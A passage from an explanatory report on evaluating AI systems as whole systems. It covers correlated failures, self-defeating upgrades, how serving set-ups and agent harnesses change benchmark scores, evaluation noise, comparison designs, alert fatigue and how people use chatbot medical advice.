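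Failures at different steps are often not independent, because a hard case tends to be hard at several steps. If ten steps each fail on 5% of X-rays and the failures are independent, about 60% of X-rays get through all ten. If every step fails on the same 5%, because those X-rays are badly blurred, 95% get through. If no X-ray fails at more than one step, the failure rates add up to 50% and only half get through. Testing each step separately therefore leaves a range from 50% to 95%, and only running the whole series can narrow it.

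Checks and retries raise the total. Suppose that software checks each step's result and repeats the step once if the check finds an error. Let d be the share of failures that the check detects, and s the chance that a retry succeeds after a failure. If the check never rejects a correct result, the step's success rate becomes:

p + (1 − p) × d × s.

| Ten steps, each 95% reliable at the first attempt | One step | All ten |
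|---|---|---|
| No check | 95% | 60% |
| Check finds every failure, retry succeeds 95% of the time | 99.75% | 98% |
| Check finds 80% of failures, retry succeeds 95% of the time | 98.8% | 89% |
| Check finds every failure, retry succeeds 50% of the time | 97.5% | 78% |
| Check finds 80% of failures, retry succeeds 50% of the time | 97% | 74% |

In the second and third rows, a retry has the usual 95% chance of success, regardless of why the first attempt failed. That is reasonable after a dropped network connection, but a model that misread a blurred scan will probably misread it again. Correlated errors also weaken checks. If a second copy of the model reviews the first one's answer, it is likely to accept the errors that both make. A different kind of check, such as looking up the booking in the database, shares fewer errors with the model.

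### When a better component makes the system worse

Suppose three programs each decide whether an X-ray shows cancer, and the system follows the majority. Program A is right 92% of the time, B and C are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right 97.6% of the time. The developers replace C with a new version that is also right 92% of the time but makes its errors on exactly the same images as A. A and C now always give the same answer, so the majority always matches A and the system's accuracy falls to 92%, even though C has improved. A new voting rule would not recover the loss, because C's answer adds no information to A's.

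Sculley and colleagues warned about this effect in combinations of models. Wu, Guo and colleagues studied it more generally in *Fixes That Fail* (2021). They call it a self-defeating improvement when a new upstream model does better on its own test but a downstream model that uses its output does worse, even after the downstream model is retrained. Overlapping errors are one cause. In another of their examples, two upstream models make opposite errors that the downstream model has learned to cancel out, and correcting one of the errors removes information the downstream model needs.

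The experiment used a system like those in self-driving cars. One model compares images from two side-by-side cameras and estimates each point's disparity, which is how far it shifts between the images. Distance equals a constant divided by disparity. If the constant is 400, a point with a disparity of 40 is 10 metres away, and one with a disparity of 8 is 50 metres away. Estimating each disparity one unit too low, at 39 and 7, adds about 0.3 metres to the near point's estimated distance and about 7 metres to the far point's.

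Wu and colleagues trained the original model to minimise errors in distance, which favoured accuracy at far points. They trained its replacement to minimise errors in disparity, the quantity on which they tested both. The average error fell from 1.28 to 1.21, but the replacement was less accurate at long range, where most of the cars were. They then retrained two car detectors on its output. The detectors' average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects both missed objects and false detections, fell from 39.9 to 38.8 and from 33.6 to 32.8. These drops are small and reported without error margins, so the decline in detection is less certain than the mechanism that would explain it.

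One pedestrian detector's score fell from 34.4 to 27.6 with the new disparity model, even though the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new model was better than the old one. The detector's training had also included distant pedestrians, whose outlines were now noisier, and this probably made it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When Wu and colleagues trained only on nearby pedestrians, the new disparity model beat the old one with both detectors, by 34.2 to 30.5 and by 46.1 to 44.1. For the first detector, 34.2 is about the same as the old model's score with the original training. The second detector gained about three points over its original 43.0, so the upgrade helped there, but only after the team also changed the detector's training.

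### How the serving set-up changes a model's results

Several companies may host the same language model weights (the numbers the model learned in training), and each uses its own serving software to handle requests and answers. The host limits the number of images and the length of the answer, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). If an answer reaches the length limit halfway through a table, the rest is missing and the next program may be unable to read any of the answer.

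The host also supplies a tool-call parser. A model requests a tool by writing text in a particular format, and the parser converts that text into a command with a tool name and arguments. If the parser is built for a slightly different format, a correct request never reaches the tool, and the model appears to have failed. Many hosts also reduce numerical precision to save memory, rounding each weight from 16 bits to 8. *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026) cites evidence that the resulting errors are concentrated in multi-step arithmetic and exact numerical answers.

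Stenstrom and colleagues at the software company Iterate.ai ran the same model weights, at the same 8-bit precision, on 128 office tasks through two hosts. The model scored 26.12 through the first host and 62.25 through the second. They later found that the first host rejected requests with more than four images, while their largest task needed 13. The second advertised answers of up to 262,144 tokens but stopped at 32,768. They ran the tasks only once per host and do not show how much of the gap these limits explain.

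In another comparison, the same model at the same precision scored 77.38 through one serving set-up and 82.54 through another. The interval for the difference runs from 0.11 to 10.60, and the version of the test harness also changed, so the serving set-up may not account for all of the difference. Still, a buyer cannot assume that a published score will hold for the same model from another supplier.

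Stenstrom and colleagues audited 18 earlier benchmarks and found that none of those measuring capability first checked what the host could do. MLPerf Inference, which measures speed, does fix the whole set-up. The team knows of no published score in which a host's limit was counted against the model, but leaderboards do not keep the records that would reveal one. They propose sending trial requests before scoring, including one with 13 images, one that requires a choice among 25 tools and one that needs a very long answer. An organisation can do the same with the largest requests it expects to make.

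### Integration tests for a system with a model in it

A *schema* lists the fields that a message must contain, with the type and permitted values of each. Software can check every message against it and reject, for instance, an X-ray without a patient number. But a schema that only required a number would have accepted the orbiter's thruster file. The unit needs a separate field, and testers should compare some values with an independent source, as the navigators could have done with the spacecraft's own data. Sculley and colleagues similarly warn about bare numbers inside machine learning systems, where the same 0.3 could be a prediction or a decision threshold.

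Testers can also send a few stored cases through the full live system and compare the model's inputs and outputs with those from the standalone evaluation. If the model scores the same X-ray 0.81 in the laboratory and 0.64 in the hospital, something between the archive and the model is altering the image.

*Fault injection* means causing failures on purpose to see how the rest of the system responds. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Integration Testing*, such tests should show that components both exchange data correctly and fail gracefully. For the X-ray program, testers might disconnect the archive, cut an image file in half, deliver the same examination twice or make the model return an empty answer. They need to decide beforehand what should happen in each case. The most dangerous result is probably an unanalysed image that looks the same on screen as one the model found clear,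 so the radiologist should see it marked "not analysed".

Slow responses need tests of their own. Most programs stop waiting after a set time, called a timeout, and many then try again. Ten steps that each allow three attempts of 30 seconds can take 15 minutes to fail, which is too long if a patient is waiting. A retry can also repeat an action that has already worked. Suppose an agent books a CT slot, but the confirmation arrives after the timeout. The agent tries again, and the patient ends up with two slots. Testers can reproduce this by delaying the confirmation and counting the bookings. The usual solution is to give each request an identifier, so that the booking software ignores a repeat. Tests of the joined system can reveal other kinds of repetition, such as the loop of alerts that testers found in AI Consult, an assistant for clinicians.

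Before an update, a team can replay recorded traffic by running stored real requests, for example from one week, through the old and new versions and comparing the results. With a language model, the team should first run the old version twice to see how much its answers vary without an update. It should also compare results separately for each scanner, ward or type of patient, since an average can hide a large change in a small group. During the replay, a dummy program has to replace any software that acts on the world, so that the test doesn't, for example, book real appointments.

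Replay works less well for agents. The recording contains the tools' replies only to requests the old version made, and a new version may look up a scan the old one never opened. The team then needs a simulated archive that can answer any request, and has to test it against the real archive.

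## Agent harnesses: the software that runs the model

The harness handles every request an agent makes to its tools and determines how much of each reply reaches the model. The same model can therefore score very differently in two harnesses, and a leaderboard that lists only the model's name attributes the whole result to the model.

### One turn of an agent

*MedicalHarness* defines a harness as three procedures: C builds the context (the text the model receives), U carries out the model's action and updates the state, and T determines when to stop. The state is everything that carries over from one turn to the next, including the history, files, any plan, the condition of outside software, and the remaining budget.

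If s is the state and π is the model, each turn consists of:

c = C(s), then a ~ π(· | c), then (o, s′) ~ U(· | s, a).

Here c is the context, a the action, o the observation returned and s′ the new state. The symbol ~ means the result is partly random, since a model can write different text from the same context and a website can respond differently to the same click. The loop repeats until T signals a stop.

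Suppose the hospital's agent is booking a follow-up CT scan:

1. The harness puts together the instructions, the radiologist's report, the descriptions of the tools and the results of earlier turns.
2. The model writes a request to search for free CT slots on Thursday.
3. The harness sends the request to the booking software and gets back two free slots.
4. It adds the request and the two slots to the history and deducts the tokens used from the budget.
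5. It checks whether the model has finished or a limit has run out. If neither has happened, the next turn begins.

The model retains nothing between turns, so if the harness leaves the radiologist's report out of the context, even a very capable model has to work without it.

Harnesses do each of these jobs differently. *Context management* keeps the text within the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can take in at once. When the history gets too long, many harnesses keep only the recent turns in full and have the model summarise the older ones. This lets the task continue, but a summary may omit a detail that matters later, such as the date a patient stopped taking a drug.

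*Planning* gives the model a tool for listing steps and marking them as done, and the harness shows the current list on every turn. *Tool exposure* is how the model learns which tools it has. A harness can describe every tool in the context, which takes up space, or offer a search function that reveals a tool only when the model looks for it.

### Dividing a score between the model and the harness

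To find out how much each part matters, researchers run several models in several harnesses and repeat each run. They can then write every score as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run deviation.

The model effect is a model's average across all harnesses minus the overall average, and the harness effect is a harness's average across all models minus the overall average. The interaction is what remains of a model-harness pair's average after subtracting the overall average and both effects. It is large when a harness suits some models much better than others.

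Take two invented models, each tested in two harnesses:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Model B | 65 | 63 | 64 |
| Average | 62.5 | 66.5 | 64.5 |

The four scores differ from their average of 64.5 by −4.5, 5.5, 0.5 and −1.5, and the squared differences add up to 53. Each model's average is 0.5 from the overall average, so the model accounts for 4 × 0.5² = 1 of the 53. Each harness's average is 2 from the overall average, so the harness accounts for 4 × 2² = 16. Model A would score 64.5 + 0.5 − 2 = 63 in harness 1 if these were the only two effects, but it scores 60. Each of the four scores is 3 points from its prediction, so the interaction accounts for 4 × 3² = 36.

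Model B does better in harness 1 and model A does better in harness 2, so A's one-point lead in the averages is of little use to anyone choosing a model for one of these harnesses. Each model-harness pair was run only once, so the 36 also includes chance variation, which only repeated runs can separate out.

Some studies instead compare *harness variance* with *model variance*. Harness variance is how much a model's score varies between harnesses, averaged over models. Model variance is how much scores vary between models in the same harness, averaged over harnesses. In the example they are 13 and 9.25, a ratio of 1.4, even though the harness effect is 16 times the model effect. The full breakdown is more informative because the interaction of 36 counts towards both variances, which brings the ratio closer to 1.

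### A controlled experiment on medical tasks

*MedicalHarness* tested five open-weight models in five harnesses: OpenClaw, Hermes, ZeroClaw, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. It hosted all the models with the same serving software and left the released harnesses almost unchanged. Each of the 25 model-harness pairs attempted 107 tasks three times, for a total of 8,025 runs of up to one hour each.

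In 32 tasks, the agent had to choose and complete clinical calculations using a patient's record, and in 23 it had to find one fact in a history of 70 to 100 consultations. In another 28, it had to process clinical data, for example by listing every trial a patient could join. The other 24 took place in a browser, where the agent might have to resolve an insurance denial.

| Share of the variation in scores | Calculation | Retrieval | Data processing | Browser | Average |
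|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 73% | 47% | 36% | 73% | 58% |
| Harness | 5% | 25% | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| Interaction | 10% | 14% | 14% | 9% | 12% |
| Run to run | 12% | 13% | 40% | 8% | 18% |

On average, the harness and its interaction with the model account for about a quarter of the variation. The run-to-run share is high in data processing because even the best model-harness pair succeeded in only about 10% of those tasks, so a few lucky runs made a large difference.

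No harness was best for every model and task type. The leading harness beat the runner-up by a margin clearly larger than chance would explain in only 2 of the 20 combinations of model and task type, and both times the leader was Claude Code running GPT-OSS-120B.

In calculation and retrieval, the harnesses differed mainly in how often a run ended with an answer. On questions that a model answered in every harness, its scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. Answer rates for the same model differed by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses. With the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, ZeroClaw ran out of time in 50 of 96 calculation runs. An optional ZeroClaw feature that reminds the model to save its answer raised the same model's retrieval score from 0.42 to 0.51.

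The way a benchmark collects answers can produce similar differences. In about one in six retrieval runs that produced an answer, the agent gave it in its final message but did not write it to the required file. The team counted these answers, but if they had read only the file, Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B's retrieval scores would have fallen from 0.55–0.71 to 0.20–0.43, and the ranking of harnesses would have changed.

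Product harnesses differ in many ways, so the team also built a simple one in which they could switch off one mechanism at a time. They limited its input to about 65,000 tokens because the product harnesses, which used the models' full context windows, summarised the history in only 2% to 5% of runs. The table shows how two models' scores changed on two kinds of task.

| Mechanism switched off | Qwen3.6, retrieval | Qwen3.6, browser | GPT-OSS, retrieval | GPT-OSS, browser |
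|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full score) | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Context management | −0.12 | −0.39 | +0.06 | −0.17 |
| Planning | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.18 |
| Direct tool exposure | −0.14 | 0.00 | −0.06 | −0.15 |

Without summaries, the history exceeded the limit in 67 of Qwen3.6's 72 browser runs, and most of those runs failed. Without a plan, GPT-OSS gave up on browser tasks after a median of 63 turns instead of 176.5, while Qwen3.6 did as well as with one. GPT-OSS's browser results varied widely between repeats, so the sizes of its losses are uncertain.

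With direct tool exposure switched off, the models had to search for a tool and then run it through a special command. They found the right tool but tried to call it by name, and the harness rejected the call. This happened in 95 of Qwen3.6's 96 calculation runs. The setting was meant to save tokens, but because it didn't match how the model calls tools, Qwen3.6 used three times as many on these runs for the same score.

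### Does the harness matter more than the model?

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, a position paper from May 2026, argues that on long tasks, with leading models of similar ability, differences between harnesses often affect results as much as differences between models, or more. Its argument is based on the loop described above. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it can correct the ones it makes only if the harness shows it the error and allows another attempt.

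The paper supports this with an experiment on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software. Three models ran twice in each of three harnesses. The minimal harness had no retries, no checks and no compression of the history. The improved one added retries and compression, and the full one also checked the agent's work at every step and could return to an earlier state.

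| Tasks solved | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. Excluding run-to-run differences, the harness accounts for about 88% of the variation in this table, the interaction between harness and model for 9%, and the model for 3%. The ranking of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons, but three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a point, which is one task in one of the two runs.

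The design also favours the harness, because the researchers chose three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and included one harness that deliberately lacked features most products have. Without that harness, the ratio falls from 7.8 to about 3.3. The paper does not present 7.8 as a general figure.

Public leaderboards show large differences too. In *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), an analysis of SWE-bench entries, the typical gap between a model's best and worst harness was 15.6 percentage points, compared with 12.0 between the best and worst model in one harness. However, different teams built these entries at different times and with different amounts of effort, and even repeat entries of the same model and harness typically differed by 5.4 points.

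Some of the evidence against a large effect comes from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. METR normally uses two general-purpose harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, copies of the model suggest and rate several actions before the harness carries out the best one. Critics suspected that these harnesses held models back compared with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models.

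METR found no clear gain from using Claude Code or Codex. It repeatedly resampled its results, and Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is effectively a tie. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%. One possible reason is that people usually supervise Claude Code and Codex as they work, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. Both models are now old, but later results also show that a developer's own harness is not always the best one. On a Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard hosted by Snorkel AI, Gemini 3 Pro scored 73.9% in Terminus 2, the benchmark team's harness, and 65.8% in Google's own Gemini CLI. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same in both.

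Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, also found small differences in pass rates between harnesses. They ran two models in three open-source harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, on 50 command-line tasks. For the same model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points. With so few tasks, even the 8-point gap has an interval from 0 to 18 points, so the effect could still be sizeable.

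The difference in token use was much larger. With the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode used 1.15 million tokens per solved task, about 40 times as many as Goose's 28,000. Part of this gap may come from how the harnesses count tokens, which Vats and Golev themselves list as a possible cause. Goose's figure works out to only about 750 tokens per turn, which seems too low for an agent that resends its instructions and history each turn.

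They also found that each harness tended to fail in its own way with both models. Goose usually stopped without a solution when it failed, whereas OpenHands-SDK more often submitted a wrong one. Two harnesses with the same pass rate can therefore leave different amounts of checking to the person who receives the work, whether or not work that passes the tests is usable.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports some of the largest gaps between harnesses from a controlled comparison. GAIA consists of questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace ran five models in ReAct and in two harnesses with more structure, one with separate planner, actor and rater roles and one that writes a full plan before acting. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in the harness with three roles. These figures leave out runs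 that failed because of a software fault at the provider. With those runs counted as wrong, the largest gap for Opus was 14 points instead of 28.

The ReAct harness also had a different web tool and no text editor. The two structured harnesses had identical tools, and they multiplied Opus's odds of a correct answer by similar factors, about 3.3 and 3.6. The tools may therefore explain much of the gap. That would still be a harness effect, since the tools are part of the harness, but the gap is weak evidence that dividing the work into roles helps. The results did not support Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on the harness. GPT-5.5's scores on the harder questions varied by only 6 points across harnesses, while Opus's varied more than those of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6.

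*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest data, covering 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. On a web-navigation benchmark, the better harness depended on the model: Claude models did better in Browser-Use, and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct. In another comparison, specialised harnesses beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 runs on a benchmark of reproducing research papers and in 11 of 12 on a benchmark of bug reports, but the general-purpose harness was usually cheaper.

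Kapoor and colleagues also used a language model to search the agents' logs for causes of failure. On three benchmarks, agents had run into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. In one case, the benchmark required a blank answer if the agent found nothing, but the harness required an answer with a marker. Some models then explained why they had not answered, which the benchmark scored as wrong.

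Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboard's data and found that, after allowing for price and benchmark, the choice of harness explained more of the variation in accuracy than the choice of model. Most of their comparisons are between a specialised harness and the same general-purpose one, so the effect might be smaller with a better general-purpose harness.

### Why the studies disagree

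Task length probably explains some of the disagreement, because small differences in reliability add up over many steps. If a better harness raises each step's success rate from 98% to 99%, and failures are independent, the success rate rises by about 5 percentage points for a five-step task and about 24 for a fifty-step task. In the *MedicalHarness* experiment, summaries likewise mattered most in the long browser tasks. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because METR's tasks can also be long and it found no clear gain.

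The choice of models also matters, because if all the models in a study are about equally good, the model can account for little of the variation. In the retrieval tasks in *MedicalHarness*, harness variance was 1.45 times model variance among the three main models, but only 0.64 times with two more models included. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* states that its claim would be false if model variance were larger than harness variance on long tasks with comparable leading models. The five-model result does not settle that, because those models are small and differ widely in ability.

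The studies with the largest gaps also tend to compare a good harness with a poor or unsuitable one. The gap of nearly 48 points mentioned at the start of this report was between a harness built for coding and a general-purpose one. METR, by contrast, compared finished products with harnesses that its own staff had used and improved for some time. Once a harness handles errors and long histories well, further improvements may add little to the pass rate, even if they still change the cost.

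A harness can also do so much that the model hardly matters. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, examined a data-collection benchmark in which the harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Two leading models each scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script without any language model scored 96.8. The benchmark also graded the format of the submitted data, not whether the data were correct. When the researchers let the models make the decisions and graded whether the data were correct, scores for eight models ranged from 0 to 0.97 out of 1.

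These explanations fit the results, but they come from comparing studies that differ in many other ways. A direct test would vary task length, the spread of models and the quality of harnesses within one experiment.

### Computing resources and chance

The performance of an agent that writes and runs programs also depends on the computer it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (2026) reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, differed by 6 percentage points between the settings with the most and the least computing resources. This difference is often larger than the gap between top-ranked models, as gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026) points out.

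Terminal-Bench specifies an amount of memory for each task. According to ZenML, Anthropic's test software treated that amount as both a guarantee and a strict maximum. If a program briefly needs more, for example while installing a large software package, the computer may shut it down, and the task fails even if the model's approach was right. With a higher limit, the same actions would succeed. The serving set-up can also change scores, as it did with the two hosts of the same model weights.

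Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since adopted Anthropic's method. For version 4.0 of the benchmark, they report running the tasks with ample resources and then choosing settings that did not affect the results. Each task now has an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely or never reach.

The tasks can also contain errors. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Correcting them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking of 19 agents. Defects shared by all agents affect their scores more than their ranking. Unequal resources can change the ranking too, because they affect only some agents.

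Results also vary when the set-up stays the same. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of agents on SWE-bench Verified. An agent's pass rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run they used. The standard deviation was more than 1.5 points even at the setting meant to make a model's output most predictable. If two agents' scores each have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so a 3-point lead from one run each could easily be chance.

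### Choosing a fair comparison

A *locked-harness* comparison runs every model in the same harness. A *factorial* design runs every model in every harness. In a *best-effort* comparison, each model runs in the harness that suits it best. The invented example from earlier gives a different result for each:

| Design | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Locked, harness 1 | B leads, 65 to 60 | Which model is better in harness 1? |
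| Locked, harness 2 | A leads, 70 to 63 | Which model is better in harness 2? |
| Factorial | A leads by 1 on average, but the order reverses | How far does the ranking depend on the harness? |
| Best effort | A leads, 70 to 65 | How well can each model do in a harness that suits it? |

Locking the harness, so that every model runs in the same one, is the cheapest option and makes the comparison easy to repeat. But the chosen harness may suit one developer's models better. METR's early measurements suggest that Claude Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so locking either harness would favour one of the models.

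Best effort avoids that problem, but it favors the developer who tries the most harnesses. Suppose five harnesses are equally good for a model and each measured score has a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the five scores will be, on average, about 2.3 points too high. A team can avoid this bias by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another. It should also give each model a similar amount of time and money for tuning.

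A factorial design can be as small as two models in two harnesses, but its cost grows quickly. Adding more tasks is not a substitute for adding harnesses. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how reliably benchmarks rank models, on a scale from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). With unlimited tasks on one benchmark, reliability can rise no higher than:

V(model) / (V(model) + V(interaction) / number of harnesses),

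where V is the variance from each source. If the two variances are equal, the limit is 0.67 with two harnesses and 0.89 with eight, however many tasks the benchmark has.

Across the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Hardy and colleagues found reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking model-harness pairs, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking models alone. Adding unlimited tasks would have raised the reliabilities for models alone by at most 0.10, while spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one was projected to raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. The estimates for models alone are rough because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses.

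Whichever design a team uses, readers need to know what it ran. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* proposes publishing a "Harness Card" with every score. The card would list the computing environment and budgets, tools, context management, retry rules, logs, output checks and the agent's permissions. *Infrastructure configuration affects agentic coding evals as much as model capability*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, advises readers to be sceptical of gaps below 3 percentage points when such details are missing.

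An organisation that has already chosen a harness only needs to know how models perform in that harness, on its own computers and within its own budget. It should record the harness version along with the model's. *Coding Agents Have Converged* lists three entries from one team that used the same harness and the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on different dates. The entries solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks.

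## How people read and use the output

In the chest X-ray program, the radiologist has to notice the system's mark, understand what it refers to, decide whether to believe it, and combine it with what they already know, such as an old scar on the patient's lung. A correct output can fail to help at any of these steps, and a wrong one can do harm if it changes the mind of a radiologist who would otherwise have been right.

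### Alerts that people stop reading

*Alert fatigue* occurs when people receive many alerts, most of them false or unhelpful, and start responding to fewer of them, including the true ones. Researchers who study how people work with machines call this neglect *disuse*, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that false alarms often cause it. Neglect can be sensible. With the first Epic sepsis model, Michigan staff would have had to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, so a nurse who ignored a single alert would usually have been right.

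A more sensitive program can help fewer patients because of alert fatigue. Suppose an X-ray program flags 80% of cancers and radiologists open 70% of all alerts, true or false. They then see alerts for 56% of the cancers. The hospital lowers the threshold so that the program flags 90% of cancers, but false alarms double and radiologists open only half of the alerts. They now see alerts for 45% of the cancers, even though sensitivity measured in a standalone evaluation would rise by ten points.

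People can also stop using a tool that never interrupts them. SHAKED is a decision support system for emergency departments, built on several language models. Doctors open it when they want advice. A study in *Nature Medicine* followed 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel units, one of which had the tool. Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that use still fell from 68% to 30% during the study, and that each additional hour on shift cut the odds of a doctor opening the tool by 28%. At that rate, a doctor with a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 17% chance six hours later.

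Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but later hours can be busier too. Tiredness within a shift also does not explain why use fell over four weeks, since doctors start each shift afresh. Some of the early use may have been curiosity. The odds of doctors using the tool were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that they kept it for cases where they expected it to help. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, but doctors used the tool too little for that comparison to show what the advice would achieve if they read it regularly. Syfrah (2025) reproduces a registry entry, apparently for the same study, that describes it as observational, so differences between the units could also have affected the result.

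Some hospitals no longer rely on staff to notice an alert. Nahass and colleagues evaluated a system that automatically calls the hospital's rapid response team when a patient seems to be deteriorating. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, reports that fewer inpatients died with the automatic calls and that the team went out more often. The link with lower mortality is an association, so other changes in care may have contributed. Developers can also improve the alert itself. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), a conference abstract, reports that clinicians accepted a sepsis alert more readily after developers added a language model to it, with no delay in antibiotics.

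### How members of the public used chatbots

People using a chatbot supply the input as well as read the output, so misunderstandings can arise in both directions. The Oxford experiment mentioned earlier, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, preprint April 2025, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026), measured both kinds. It randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

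Each participant played a patient in one or two of ten written scenarios, such as one about a student with a sudden, severe headache. They chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

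| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions a relevant condition when talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names a relevant condition afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group did better than the model users at naming conditions, with odds 1.76 times as high. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of action, which was correct in only 43% of all responses.

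The table shows two separate drops in performance. The models mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversation than when they had the whole scenario, partly because users left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models also made mistakes. When two users described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

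The second loss came after a model had mentioned a relevant condition. Users listed a relevant condition in their final answer in only about half of these conversations, even assuming that every correct answer came from the conversation. The models suggested 2.21 conditions on average, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions users then listed, 39% were correct, so users were hardly better at picking the right suggestions than someone choosing at random.

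Exam scores did not predict these failures. The researchers tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. An exam question contains the relevant facts in medical terms, and a multiple-choice question also lists the possible answers. The model doesn't have to ask a worried person about their symptoms or explain which of three suggestions matters most.

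Developers often test a chatbot with a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the part of the person, because it costs far less than recruiting people. Bean and colleagues gave a simulated user each scenario and had it consult the same models, in 300 conversations. It named relevant conditions 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, better than the human participants on both. Its performance also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, it chose the right action either in all ten conversations or in none.

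Results from simulated users also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. When the task was choosing an action, a scenario that was ten points easier for simulated users was only two or three points easier for real ones. When the task was naming conditions, the two groups' results were unrelated. This is probably because a language model playing a patient reports symptoms more completely and follows written advice more consistently than a person does. Simulated users may still expose software faults, but a team cannot use them to estimate how many real users will succeed.

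The participants used the models in 2024, and newer models are much better. A model that asks for missing symptoms could reduce the first loss. The second loss depends more on how the chatbot presents its advice, which exam scores don't measure.

In practical work, the user also has to carry out what the model describes. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading language models from mid-2025. Over eight weeks in a real laboratory, 5.2% of the group with the models completed a core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without them. Only nine people succeeded in total, too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use,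 In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% on computer-based biology tasks, where a model can supply much of the answer as text.

### Team accuracy

When a person sees a model's answer and then makes the decision, the accuracy of the two together depends on three numbers. Let a be the model's accuracy, p the chance that the person ends up right when the model is right, and q the chance that the person ends up right when the model is wrong. Team accuracy is:

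a × p + (1 − a) × q.

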